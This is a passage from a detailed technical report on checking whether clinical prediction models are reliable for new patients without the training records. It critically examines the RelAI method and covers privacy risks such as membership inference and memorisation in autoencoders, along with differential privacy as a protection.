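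A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a reversible transformation between the training data and a simple bell-shaped distribution. The developer chooses the network's weights to make the training patients as probable as possible, then ships only the weights. To score a patient, the hospital's software transforms the values x into simple coordinates z, looks up the density there, and corrects for how much the transformation stretched or squeezed the space around x:

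log p(x) = log q(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The simple density is q, and the last term is the correction. Suppose a flow for lactate alone had learned the rule z = (ln x − ln 2) / 0.5. For a lactate of 2, z is 0, q is 0.40 and the correction factor is 1, so the density is 0.40. For a lactate of 9, z is 3.0, q is 0.0043 and the correction factor is 0.22, so the density is 0.00096. Under this flow, a lactate of 9 is therefore about 400 times rarer than a lactate of 2. A real flow chains many such steps across all the variables and can fit curved or lopsided shapes that a covariance matrix can't describe.

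Waites and Cummings warn that a flow can memorise a training row even though it holds no list of patients, and they built a version with differential privacy to prevent this. A flow can also run in reverse to generate artificial patients. Nicora and colleagues suggest replacing real records with such synthetic data, which a hospital could then use for an ordinary nearest-neighbour check.

### Autoencoder reconstruction error

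An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes a patient's values into a shorter list and then tries to rebuild the original values from it. Trained on the training patients, it learns which patterns are normal for them. The score is the average squared difference between the original values x_j and the rebuilt values x̂_j:

error = (1/m) Σ_j (x_j − x̂_j)²

If an autoencoder has to compress haemoglobin and haematocrit into one number, the best simple solution is to keep their average and rebuild both values from it. Patient A's values of 2 and 2 come back unchanged, with an error of 0. Patient B's 2 and −2 come back as 0 and 0, with an error of 4. But a patient with 6 and 6 also has an error of 0, although nobody in the training data had values close to these and D² would be 38. An autoencoder therefore detects values that break the usual pattern, but it may miss extreme values that fit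 it.

All these summaries are small files. The table gives their sizes for 8 and 100 variables, with kernel density estimation on the 3,970 Indonesian training patients for comparison. The autoencoder in the table has one hidden layer, a quarter as wide as the input.

| Summary | Numbers stored | 8 variables | 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borders, two outcomes | 4m | 32 | 400 |
| Mean and covariance | m + m(m+1)/2 | 44 | 5,150 |
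| 50 prototypes | 50m | 400 | 5,000 |
| Gaussian mixture, 5 components | 5(m + m(m+1)/2) + 4 | 224 | 25,754 |
| Small autoencoder | m²/2 + 5m/4 | 42 | 5,125 |
| Kernel density estimate | nm + 1 | 31,761 | 397,001 |

Even the mixture for 100 variables takes up only about 100 kilobytes, so a developer can choose a summary by what it detects.

### Gross and subtle shifts in intensive care

The benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues is the best evidence on how summaries compare with record-based methods for tabular medical data, because it tested both on the same patients. They kept adults who had stayed in intensive care for at least 48 hours and had no missing values, which left 54,826 patients in eICU and 18,180 in MIMIC-IV. They turned each series of measurements into 42 variables by calculating six statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, over each of seven time windows. They compared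 seven density models and 17 detectors attached to a trained network.

The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar patients from familiar ones. In the first two columns, the unfamiliar patients come from the other database. In the remaining columns, they come from a group in the same database that was left out of training: patients who were not Caucasian, those first admitted to a unit other than the cardiovascular one, and those aged 70 or under. The local outlier factor needs the training records. Probabilistic PCA is a covariance summary that keeps only the directions in which patients vary most.

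| Method | eICU, other database | MIMIC-IV, other database | eICU, ethnicity | MIMIC-IV, first unit | MIMIC-IV, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Probabilistic PCA | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Autoencoder | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Normalizing flow | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Mahalanobis distance in a residual network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

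Replacing the records with a summary reduced performance very little, if at all, on these patients. Probabilistic PCA matched or beat the local outlier factor in every column. Computed inside the three types of network that Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained, the Mahalanobis distance also beat the distance to the nearest encoded training records in five of six tests on patients from the other database. On images, direct comparison with the training data has done better than summaries, so the result may not apply to radiology.

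AUROC differs far more between gross and subtle shifts than between methods. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar patients follow bell curves of the same width, a hospital that accepts false alarms on 10% of familiar patients would catch about 92% of unfamiliar patients at an AUROC of 0.97, 44% at 0.79, and 15% at 0.57. The last figure is barely above the false-alarm rate.

Some of these misses are harmless. A patient of 69 and one of 71 may be alike in every way that matters to the model, and no check could or should separate them. But overlap can't explain all of the failures. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also multiplied one variable at a time by 10, which usually produces a value no clinician would believe. On eICU, the local outlier factor detected this with an AUROC of 0.84, probabilistic PCA and the autoencoder with 0.81, and the flow with 0.70. On MIMIC-IV the figures were 0.78,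 0.77, 0.76 and 0.54, in the same order. When there are hundreds of variables, ordinary variation in the others obscures one wrong value. Keeping the records gives a small advantage here, but a range check on each variable would be a simpler way to catch such errors.

The flow is the richest summary in the table but the least dependable. It perfectly distinguished MIMIC-IV patients from eICU patients, but when the training patients came from the cardiovascular unit, it rated patients from other units as more typical than the cardiovascular patients. A density score can fail this way when unfamiliar patients have milder, more average values than familiar ones. A complex variational autoencoder for mixed data types also did badly, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.69 on patients from the other database. A developer with a table of laboratory values should start with a covariance-based summary and adopt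 a richer one only if it does better on held-out patients.

Azizmalayeri's 2026 thesis, which draws on this line of work, explains that failing to detect out-of-distribution patients can also distort evaluations of intensive-care units. Health systems judge these units partly by comparing actual deaths with the deaths a model predicted. If the model is unreliable for out-of-distribution patients, a unit that treats many of them may look better or worse than it is.

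### An autoencoder in place of the records of four hospitals

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a score also indicates where a model makes mistakes. The researchers used 10,693 patients from the five Dutch hospitals that had replaced the most aortic valves through a catheter. In each of five rounds, they trained a logistic regression on data from four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, then applied it to the fifth. An autoencoder summarized the four hospitals' data. They set the out-of-distribution threshold at the 90th percentile of the development patients' scores, so about 10% of patients from that population would exceed it.

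Earlier methods for this task train a new model to tell the development patients from the new hospital's patients, so they need both sets of records every time. An autoencoder is trained once, on the development patients' records alone, and any number of hospitals can then use it. The researchers recommend training it on patients who were not used to fit the prediction model. All the data came from a single registry, so the study tested the score but not the transfer of an autoencoder between hospitals.

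In all five rounds, the model's predictions were clearly worse for the patients above the threshold. When the fourth hospital was the new one, the error rose gradually as patients became less similar to the development data, then jumped in the least similar tenth. A hospital would hope for this pattern because it could use the model for most patients and withhold the prediction for the rest.

The measure of error was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). This score rises with the death rate even if the model is equally good. A perfectly calibrated model that gave everyone the same risk would have a Brier score of 0.029 in a group with 3% mortality and 0.074 in a group with 8%. If the unusual patients were also sicker, part of the difference in Brier score came from their higher death rate. However, the researchers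 also found differences in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the death rate in this way.

### A threshold for a hospital that supplied no data

The developer usually sets the threshold on patients held back from its own data, as in the Dutch study. Those patients come from hospitals that also contributed to the summary. At a new hospital, ordinary patients will tend to look somewhat more unusual because the laboratory or measurement habits differ, so the software will flag more than the intended 10%.

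Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, measured this effect on 14 tables of data, most of them not medical, with rows grouped by person, course, time period or similar. The detectors had to accept familiar kinds of case from new groups and reject a kind of case that was missing from the training data. Thirteen of the 14 detectors gave the familiar kinds more suspicious scores when they came from a new group. The average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on the raw variables fell only slightly, from 0.74 in an ordinary random test to 0.71 with new groups. When the distance was computed inside the model, its average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.74. A score that looks better in the developer's own tests may therefore lose much of its advantage at a new hospital.

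Wu and colleagues correct for this by leaving out one set of groups at a time and scoring it against the rest. Their method reached an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for a carefully tuned nearest-neighbour distance. They designed it for a type of model that uses labelled training records whenever it makes a prediction, so a hospital without records can't use it directly. But a developer with data from five hospitals can use the same approach. It computes the summary from four, scores the patients of the fifth, repeats this for each hospital, and sets the threshold from the pooled scores. The final summary uses all five. This adds no work for the hospital at run time, but the developer has to do it while it still has the records.

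### Why a density summary can't measure local fit

Suppose two developers have training patients with identical ages and lactates. For patients aged around 70 with a lactate near 4, the first developer's model was correct 95% of the time and the second's 60%. The two developers' means, covariance matrices, flows and autoencoders would still be the same, because none of these uses the outcomes. The 70-year-old with a lactate of 4.1 would therefore get the same reassuring score from both, even though the second model was wrong for 40% of similar patients.

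A summary that uses patient outcomes still contains nothing about the deployed model's own mistakes. Borders or means computed separately for patients who lived and patients who died show where each group lies, and a new patient about equally far from both means is probably hard to classify. But two models with very different errors could come with the same set of means.

The Dutch study may contain an example of concept drift, which both kinds of check can miss. When the researchers treated the fifth hospital as the new one and reweighted its patients to match the development data, the model still did worse than in internal testing. Mortality there was 2.8% after reweighting, compared with 3.4% at the other four hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that patients with the same measurements may have had a different risk of dying there. With 1,672 patients, though, the gap is about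 ten deaths, which chance could easily produce.

The simplest way to add local fit to a summary is to attach a result to each prototype. The developer stores each cluster's centre, the number of held-out patients in the cluster, and the share of them for whom the model was right. With 50 clusters and eight variables, that makes 500 numbers. If each cluster contains about 80 held-out patients, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 22 points for a local accuracy based on five neighbours. However, every patient in a cluster gets the same figure, even if the model is right about nearly everyone on one side of the cluster and wrong about half of those on the other. Peracchio and colleagues avoid fixed clusters by training a second small model to estimate where the first one can be trusted.

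## How does the RelAI method replace the records with two small models?

RelAI is the most complete clinical design for checking reliability without the training records, because it replaces both the density check and the local-fit check. Peracchio and colleagues, a group in Pavia that includes Nicora, described it in a 2024 preprint. Nicora's earlier check had to search the training records for each new patient. The group wanted to avoid this because the records raise privacy concerns, data owners may be unwilling to share them, and some training sets are large.

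RelAI is designed to work with any kind of classifier, to avoid relying on the classifier's own probabilities or inner workings, and to check reliability for each patient without stored training data. To meet these aims, the developer trains an autoencoder for the density check and a second classifier, called a proxy, for the local-fit check.

### The autoencoder

The density check has four steps:

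1. The developer trains the clinical model on the training records.
2. It trains an autoencoder on the predictors in the same records.
3. It chooses a threshold for the reconstruction error.
4. At run time, the hospital's software passes the new patient through the autoencoder and flags the prediction if the error is above the threshold.

RelAI's default network expands each patient's data into more numbers, whereas the autoencoder in the previous section compressed it into fewer. According to RelAI's *API Documentation*, the network's layers grow from the number of input variables to 32 more than that, then shrink back. Nothing forces such a network to lose information, so it could in principle learn to copy any patient, and the check would then pass everyone. RelAI depends on the network copying unfamiliar patients less well than the ones it trained on. To support this, Peracchio and colleagues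 cite research in which oversized autoencoders stored their training examples as attractors, points toward which an input moves when the network processes it repeatedly. RelAI processes each patient only once, so that research makes the idea plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works.

The worked example in RelAI's *Usage* guide uses a public breast-cancer dataset with 30 variables and 278 patients in the training set. Their records contain 8,340 numbers, while the default autoencoder has about 14,000 parameters. A network of that size can fit its training patients almost perfectly, so its errors on them are a poor guide to its errors on new patients from the same population. The next section considers whether the network also stores the patients' records in a form that someone could recover.

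### The proxy and its synthetic patients

RelAI puts the information that a density summary lacks, where the clinical model makes mistakes, into the proxy before release, while the developer still has the records:

1. The software makes synthetic patients from the training records. It adds random noise to continuous variables, and it draws the values of binary and integer variables at random according to how common each value is.
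2. The developer chooses an accuracy threshold and a number of neighbours, k.
3. For each synthetic patient, the software finds the k nearest real training patients and calculates the share for whom the clinical model was right. If this share reaches the threshold, the synthetic patient gets the label "reliable", and otherwise "unreliable".
4. The developer trains the proxy, a small neural network or a decision tree, to predict this label from the predictors.

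For the invented lactate model, the software adds noise to a training patient aged 71 with a lactate of 4.0 to create a synthetic patient aged 69.6 with a lactate of 4.2. The model was right about three of the five nearest real patients, which is below the threshold of 0.85, so the software labels the synthetic patient "unreliable". After training on thousands of such points, the proxy flags predictions for patients with a lactate near 4, including the 70-year-old with a lactate of 4.1. It would probably pass the 20-year-old with a lactate of 9, whose nearest training patients all died as predicted, so the autoencoder has to flag that patient.

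The synthetic patients add no evidence about the clinical model. If a developer makes 100,000 of them from 800 records, the labels still reflect the model's performance on 800 patients. If the software draws each category separately, it can also produce impossible patients, such as a man with a history of pregnancy.

Different accuracy thresholds can have the same effect because accuracy is measured on only a few neighbours. With five neighbours, the number used in both the preprint's simulation and the package's example, any threshold between 0.81 and 0.99 requires the model to be right about all five. If the model is right about 87% of patients in a region, it will be right about all five in half of random groups (0.87⁵ is 0.50). A proxy that averages over many synthetic patients should therefore switch from "unreliable" to "reliable" at about 87% accuracy, whether the developer sets the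 threshold to 0.85 or 0.90. A threshold of 0.75 requires the model to be right about at least four of the five, which gives a cut-off of about 69%.

Overfitting is a more serious problem, because the neighbours are training patients. A random forest with fully grown trees predicts nearly all of them correctly, so the proxy would learn that the model is reliable almost everywhere. The package's example reduces this risk by requiring at least 10 patients at the end of every branch. Using held-out patients as the neighbours would be safer, and a developer could do this by giving the package those patients' records instead of the training records. Correia and colleagues describe an older design with this safeguard, in which Adomavicius and Wang trained a second model to predict the first model's errors on validation data.

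Correia warns that using a second model to judge the first may simply move the reliability problem to the second. A developer can partly address this problem by testing the proxy on held-out patients before release, but a hospital with different patients will have no such test for its own population.

### What reaches the hospital

The hospital receives the autoencoder, its error threshold and the proxy. The software returns 1 for "reliable" if the patient passes both checks, and 0 otherwise. The hospital could adjust the error threshold, which is a single number. But the accuracy threshold is built into the proxy, so only someone with the labelled synthetic patients could change it.

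The proxy also fits only one version of the clinical model. Fine-tuning at each of the four health systems changed which patients Epic's sepsis model got wrong, so a proxy built for the original model would be out of date at all four. The autoencoder would still describe the original training patients correctly. Building a new proxy requires patient records with outcomes, but a hospital that fine-tunes a model has some of its own.

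Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, argue that physicians mainly need indicators of how reliable each piece of advice is. Parimbelli also worked on RelAI. A single 1 or 0 gives little information, but the package can report the two checks separately, and a doctor should see both. If the autoencoder flags a patient, the doctor might look for a faulty measurement or an unusual condition. If only the proxy flags the patient, the patient resembles those in the training data but the model often fails on similar patients, so another test may help more.

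### The simulation

Peracchio and colleagues first tested RelAI in the simulation described in the first section, where the density check flagged 938 of the 1,200 shifted points. They used 300 validation points to set the thresholds. The error threshold was the 98th percentile of the validation errors, so about 2% of ordinary points should exceed it. The accuracy threshold was 0.85, in line with the forest's accuracy on the validation set.

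The proxy flagged the band where the two classes overlapped, so the random forest must have misclassified some of its own training points there. If the forest had fitted them perfectly, the proxy would have had no errors to learn from.

The researchers compared RelAI with their earlier check, which uses borders and local accuracy, and with an uncertainty score. *An AI-based approach driven by genotypes and phenotypes* describes the uncertainty score as the entropy of the probabilities predicted by an ensemble's members, in this case the forest's trees. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the model's accuracies on the two classes.

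| Check | Balanced accuracy, passed | Balanced accuracy, flagged | Wrong predictions, passed | Wrong predictions, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelAI | 0.856 | 0.682 | 6.5% | 31.9% |
| Uncertainty score | 0.769 | 0.710 | 10.3% | 28.9% |
| Borders and local accuracy | 0.782 | 0.730 | 10.5% | 27.0% |

(The preprint reports the last two columns as Brier scores. They equal error rates here because the researchers evidently scored yes-or-no predictions and not probabilities.)

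RelAI passed nearly as many test points as the two older methods, so its advantage didn't come from making its "reliable" group look good by passing very few cases. The reported precision, recall and error rates imply that it passed roughly 61% of the points, and the others about 65%. RelAI flagged about three quarters of all the wrong predictions, compared with about 60% for each of the others. On the shifted points, both older methods drew an abrupt line through the cluster and passed everything on one side of it.

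The ranking probably depends on where the researchers put the shifted points, since the borders check separated right from wrong predictions more clearly in the 2022 simulation in the second section. Peracchio and colleagues also did not compare RelAI with a covariance summary, which is much simpler to build and did about as well as an autoencoder in the previous section's intensive-care benchmark.

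### Multiple sclerosis patients with a late diagnosis

The clinical test used patients from the Mondino hospital in Pavia who had multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres. A random forest of 500 trees predicted whether their disease would worsen, defined as scoring 3 or more on a standard disability scale at least twice within a year. The predictors included demographic details, early symptoms and the course of the patient's disability.

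Peracchio and colleagues created the shift themselves by sorting patients by diagnostic delay, the time between the start of the disease and its diagnosis. The 193 training patients and 65 validation patients all had a delay of 500 days or less. Of the 202 test patients, 37 were within that limit and 165 were above it. Most of these 165 came from the original training data, because the researchers moved everyone with a delay above 500 days into the test set.

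They then removed diagnostic delay and the closely related time since onset from the data before training the forest and the autoencoder. RelAI could therefore detect the shift only through its effect on other variables. This makes the test demanding but also realistic, because a hospital often doesn't know which difference between its patients and the developer's matters, or may not have recorded it.

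The check flagged 140 of the 202 test patients, or 69%. The flagged patients' median delay was 1,476 days, compared with 870 for the 62 who passed, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038). Peracchio and colleagues conclude that RelAI can detect shifted patients very well even without the variable that caused the shift.

Their own figures don't support that conclusion. Among the 62 patients who passed, the lower quartile of the delay was 563 days, so at most 16 of them were within the 500-day limit. The test set had 37 patients within the limit, so RelAI flagged at least 21 of them (57%). By the same reasoning, it flagged at most 35 of the 37, so it flagged 105 to 119 of the 165 shifted patients (64% to 72%). RelAI therefore flagged more than half of the new patients from the population it was supposed to accept, and it may have flagged them as often as the shifted patients.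 It did seem to respond to very long delays, since the upper quartile was 4,033 days among flagged patients and 1,781 among the others.

The likely cause is the threshold. In the simulation, the researchers set it using validation data. Here they set it to the largest error of any training patient, so that every training patient would pass. But they had trained the autoencoder for 10,000 passes through the training data, so even the largest error was probably tiny, and an ordinary new patient could easily exceed it. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the 65 validation patients' errors would have been imprecise, because only three patients lie above it, but it would have caused far fewer false alarms.

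The random forest performed poorly on the whole test set but considerably better on the 62 patients who passed the check. This is the best evidence in RelAI's favour, because the check is meant to separate good predictions from bad ones. The evidence is still limited, since an accuracy of 80% measured on 62 patients has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The doctor would also have had to do without the model for more than two thirds of the patients.

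Other checks have improved results while refusing fewer patients. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, tested the MED3pa method on four datasets. In internal validation, keeping the 93% of cases with the highest confidence improved sensitivity by 14.3% and AUROC by 5.1%. Those patients came from the same population as the training data, so the task was easier than the one in Pavia.

Peracchio and colleagues examined only the density check on the multiple sclerosis patients, so their preprint has no clinical results for the proxy, the more original half of the method.

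### Who loses the prediction

RelAI flagged some groups of patients far more often than others:

| Group | Test patients | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living in a town | 108 | 58 | 54% |
| Living in a rural area | 65 | 56 | 86% |
| Living in a city | 29 | 26 | 90% |
| Women | 141 | 92 | 65% |
| Men | 61 | 48 | 79% |
| Disease began in childhood | 14 | 13 | 93% |
| Caucasian | 197 | 135 | 69% |
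| Hispanic or Black African | 5 | 5 | 100% |

The check flagged all five non-Caucasian patients, but this could be chance, because a check that flags 69% of patients overall will flag all of any five about 16% of the time. The differences by residence are much too large for chance (p < 0.001). They are also hard to justify medically, because living in a city doesn't obviously make a case of multiple sclerosis unusual. City patients may have been rare in the training data, which would have given the autoencoder few examples for learning to rebuild their records.

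An autoencoder's error includes every variable, whether or not the clinical model relies on it. RelAI may therefore have withheld good predictions from city patients if the random forest made little use of residence, but the flags protected these patients if the forest was less accurate for them. A developer can check which is true by comparing the model's accuracy on flagged patients in each group.

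Peracchio and colleagues suggest using RelAI to detect unfairness, and it could help a developer notice which groups the training data cover poorly. Using the same flags to decide who gets a prediction is riskier, because in this test nine in ten city patients would have gone without one.

### The journal version and outside use

The journal version, *RelAI* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), again used one synthetic dataset and one group of multiple sclerosis patients. It reports that predictions marked reliable were more accurate, and that being marked reliable was associated with sex, residence and eye symptoms. In the preprint, only residence of these three was statistically significant, so the flags or the analysis must have changed. Results from one disease still can't show how well RelAI works in intensive care or on sepsis patients.

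The journal version also describes RelAI as ensuring regulatory compliance, which is too strong. A check on each prediction could help a hospital meet the AI Act's requirements for human oversight, but a reliability score is not proof of compliance under either the AI Act or the Medical Device Regulation. The developer would also have to show that the autoencoder does not contain personal data.

A related paper, *End-User Confidence in Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictions Applied to Biomedical Data* (Peracchio and Nicora, 2025), replaces the search of the training records with a compact structure that the developer prepares in advance. On simulated data and several biomedical cases, the structure's confidence estimates agreed closely with those of earlier methods (F-score above 0.965). This is good evidence that a small file can reproduce the older checks' flags, but it will also reproduce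 any mistakes in them.

No published evidence shows that a hospital outside the original group has used RelAI on its patients. The benchmark by Correia and colleagues could have provided an independent comparison, but it covered only methods that don't require training another model, which excludes RelAI. The University of Pavia's repository lists two citations of the journal paper in Scopus and three in Web of Science. The software is free to try, but it is under active development, according to its front page, and the installation instructions use a test version of Python's package index.

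## Can patients be recovered from a summary, and what does protecting them cost?

A developer that deletes every training record can still disclose facts about individual patients by releasing the reference summary, because it computed the summary from their records. Someone who obtains the summary might read one patient's value directly, rebuild a whole record, or confirm that a particular person was in the training data. The risk depends on the kind of summary, how many numbers it holds and how many patients contributed to them. A regulator would consider the same facts when deciding whether the summary is anonymous.

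### Values and records that survive in the file

The borders in the density check by Nicora and colleagues are the clearest example of a summary that can expose patients. Each border is one real patient's value, and because each outcome has its own borders, they can reveal what happened to that patient. Suppose the youngest patient whose multiple sclerosis worsened was 19. A classmate who knows that this patient was the only 19-year-old the clinic treated can learn from the file that the disease worsened.

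Moving the borders inwards protects these patients but causes many false alarms when the dataset is small. If a developer with 193 patients and eight unrelated variables required at least ten patients to lie beyond each border, 58% of ordinary patients would fall outside at least one border.

Prototypes from subtractive clustering or instance selection reveal more, because each is a patient's entire record. Instance selection is the riskier of the two because it tends to keep unusual patients, who are easy to recognise. Cluster averages are safer if the clusters are large. In a cluster of five, anyone who knows the average and four patients' values can work out the fifth patient's values by subtraction.

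RelAI's synthetic patients are slightly blurred copies of real patients' measurements, so they should also stay with the developer, even though sharing them would let hospitals adjust the accuracy threshold.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker usually already has a person's record and learns only that the person was in the training data. That can still be sensitive. If a developer trained a model on routine blood tests from an HIV clinic, learning that someone was in the training data effectively reveals that they have HIV.

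Averages can reveal membership when there are enough of them. Homer and colleagues showed this in 2008 for genetic data. They compared a person's value Y at each genetic marker with the average M in a group's mixed DNA and the average P in a reference population:

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

A positive D means the person is closer to the group than to the population. A single marker gives almost no evidence of membership, because one person barely changes a group average. But a member shifts every average slightly toward their own value, and over hundreds of thousands of markers these shifts add up to a clear signal. The US National Institutes of Health responded by removing such group statistics from open access.

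The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for reference summaries. If a developer releases p roughly independent statistics computed from n patients, the attacker's score for a member differs from the score for a non-member by about √(p/n) standard deviations. The table applies this rule to an attacker who has the person's exact record, knows the wider population's averages well, and, before seeing the summary, considers the person equally likely to be a member or a non-member.

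| Summary | Statistics, p | Patients, n | √(p/n) | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means and covariances, 8 variables | 44 | 3,970 | 0.11 | 52% |
| Means and covariances, 8 variables | 44 | 193 | 0.48 | 59% |
| Means and covariances, 100 variables | 5,150 | 193 | 5.2 | Over 99% |
| Averages of 500,000 genetic markers | 500,000 | 1,000 | 22 | Practically all |

Correlated variables carry less information, so the true figures for laboratory values would be lower. Even so, a covariance matrix that is harmless for the Indonesian hospital's 3,970 patients could expose participants in a small study with many variables.

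A check's results can also reveal whether someone was in the training data. In the multiple sclerosis experiment, Peracchio and colleagues set the error threshold so that every training patient would pass, but at most 16 of the 37 new patients from the same population did. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone from this population was in the training data, and runs the check on that person's exact values. If the check flags the person, they were not in the training data. If they pass, the chance that they were rises to about 70%. This estimate is rough because it depends on 37 patients, and anyone with these records would already know the diagnosis. Setting the threshold from held-out patients would remove the guarantee that every training patient passes, but training patients would probably still have smaller errors than other people.

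### A public cancer model and a cohort of 35 patients

The prediction model itself can reveal which patients were in its training data, even when the model is very simple. In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026), Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues attacked LORIS, a logistic regression with only 22 parameters, hosted on a US government website, that predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy. They tried to identify which of six public patient cohorts the developers had used for training.

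The researchers trained many imitation models on different combinations of the cohorts, then trained a classifier to recognise the trace that each cohort leaves in a model's parameters or answers. Given the published parameters of LORIS, the classifier picked out the correct cohort of 964 patients with near certainty and rejected the other five. When the researchers instead reconstructed the parameters from the website's rounded answers, the classifier gave the correct cohort a probability of 0.99, but it also gave 0.81 to a second cohort that the developers had used only for testing. This mistake is understandable because the two cohorts came from the same original dataset, but it shows that the attack can't always separate similar groups.

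A harder test used models trained either on the 964 patients alone or on those patients plus a cohort of 35 people with rare tumours. The table shows the percentage of models for which the attack correctly determined whether the cohort was included, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Model | From yes-or-no answers | From probabilities | From parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one training run | 60% | 62% | 71% |
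| Logistic regression, averaged over many runs | 51% | 92% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 53% | 54% | 52% |

The LORIS developers averaged many training runs to make the model more stable, which also made the attack much stronger. Averaging removes the random differences between runs, so the effect of adding 35 patients is easier to detect.

The attacker had complete copies of all six cohorts and knew how the developers trained LORIS, but learned only whether a whole cohort was included. Recognising one person among 964 would be harder, so these results don't mean that anyone could extract a patient from the model. The attack still weakens the assumption that a model is safe because it has only a few dozen parameters. Hospitals that exchange parameters while training a model together expose the same kind of information. A hospital that receives a reference summary also has the model, so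 the developer has to consider what the two reveal together.

### Autoencoders that store their training examples

An autoencoder can store complete training records even though it contains no visible list of them. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained one on 500 small photographs until it reproduced them almost perfectly. They then fed it damaged copies of the photographs and repeatedly fed each output back in until it stopped changing. This often recovered the original photograph, even when half of it had been covered.

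To see why, suppose a one-variable autoencoder has learned to return 4 when given a lactate of 4, and that it halves the distance to 4 for nearby inputs. If each output is fed back in, an input of 5 becomes 4.5, then 4.25, then 4.125, and approaches 4. The training value is called an attractor because nearby inputs move towards it. If the network had learned to copy its input instead, 5 would remain 5 on every pass, and the outputs would not reveal that the training patient had a lactate of 4.

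With many variables, the test uses the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that describes how each output responds to each input. A training example that the network reproduces exactly is an attractor if all the Jacobian's eigenvalues at that point are below 1 in absolute value. All 500 photographs met this condition. The researchers also started from 40,000 other photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and every end point they found was a training photograph. An attacker would therefore not have needed to start from a damaged copy. Other networks in the study had attractors that were not training examples, so an attacker could not always tell a real record from an invented one.

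Peracchio and colleagues cite this research in support of RelAI's autoencoder. For privacy, though, it is more a reason for caution than support, because the network kept all 500 examples in recoverable form.

Whether RelAI's autoencoder does the same depends on its size and training. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained until the average squared error was at most 10⁻⁸, which is a typical error of about four days if ages from 0 to 100 years are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They also needed large networks. A network with 31 hidden layers of 512 units each stored 99 of 100 handwritten digits, while one with 11 layers of 128 units stored only two. The default network in the RelAI documentation is smaller than either. In the package's breast-cancer example, which has 278 training patients, it has seven hidden layers of at most 62 units each.

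*How Much Training Data is Memorized in Overparameterized Autoencoders?* (Abitbul and Dar, 2023) adds that a perfect fit usually requires more numbers in the middle layer than there are training examples. RelAI's default has far fewer, which is somewhat reassuring.

One reason for concern is that RelAI uses the same activation function, cos x − x, as the network that stored the 500 photographs. Data with few variables can also be memorised. Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, trained a large network on 100 points with only three variables each, and most of the 1,000 starting points they tried ended at a training point. They found attractors even when they stopped training early. They also proved that a network can have an arbitrarily small average error on new data and still store every training example as an attractor. A developer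 therefore can't rule out memorisation by showing that the autoencoder works well on new patients.

An attacker does not always need a near-perfectly fitted network. Abitbul and Dar developed a stronger method that estimates which parts of a damaged image are missing while it restores them. They tested it on a network trained on 25,000 images to an error of 10⁻⁴, or about a year of age on the scale above. From images with many missing pixels, the method approximately restored between 45% and 57% of the originals, depending on the pattern of damage. Simply applying the network repeatedly restored between 1% and 8%. In a control with the most tightly fitted networks, the method accurately restored no images from outside the training data, so it was relying on memorized training images and not just on general features of images.

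In medicine, the equivalent attacker would know a patient's age, sex and home town and want the laboratory results. But all these experiments used images or simple geometric points, so they did not test how much someone could recover from an autoencoder trained on patient records.

### Why a narrow middle layer changes the case

An autoencoder with a narrow middle layer usually can't reproduce every training patient exactly, and a patient it doesn't reproduce can't be an attractor. The network from the earlier example compresses haemoglobin and haematocrit into their average, so it turns a patient's standardised values of 1 and 2 into 1.5 and 1.5. Putting that result through again changes nothing. Every pair of equal values is stable in this way, so stability doesn't distinguish training patients from other points. The network reveals very little beyond the fact that the two measurements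 usually agree.

The middle layer must have few units compared with the number of variables, and the rest of the network must also be limited in size. A very large network could in principle assign each patient a unique number and rebuild the record from it, even with a single unit in the middle layer.

For a wide autoencoder such as RelAI's default, privacy and usefulness can conflict directly. A wide network that simply copied its input would store no patient data, but the check would pass everyone. If the network instead pulls inputs towards the training patients, unfamiliar patients get a large error and the check works, but an attacker may be able to use that pull to find the training patients. A working check doesn't prove that the network has stored anyone, because it may reproduce unfamiliar patients badly just because it never saw any like them. Even so, a developer who can choose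 should prefer the narrow design, or a covariance summary, which did about as well in the intensive-care benchmark.

A developer who keeps the wide network can at least test whether patients can be recovered from it before release. The developer can compute the eigenvalues at each training patient, apply the network repeatedly to random values and incomplete records, and compare the end points with the training data. The developer should also try Abitbul and Dar's stronger method. Recovering any patients would be a clear reason not to ship the file, but other attacks might still succeed even if these recover none.

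### Differential privacy

Testing can't cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Differential privacy offers a guarantee against all of them by adding random noise while the developer computes the summary. Waites and Cummings give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

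Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

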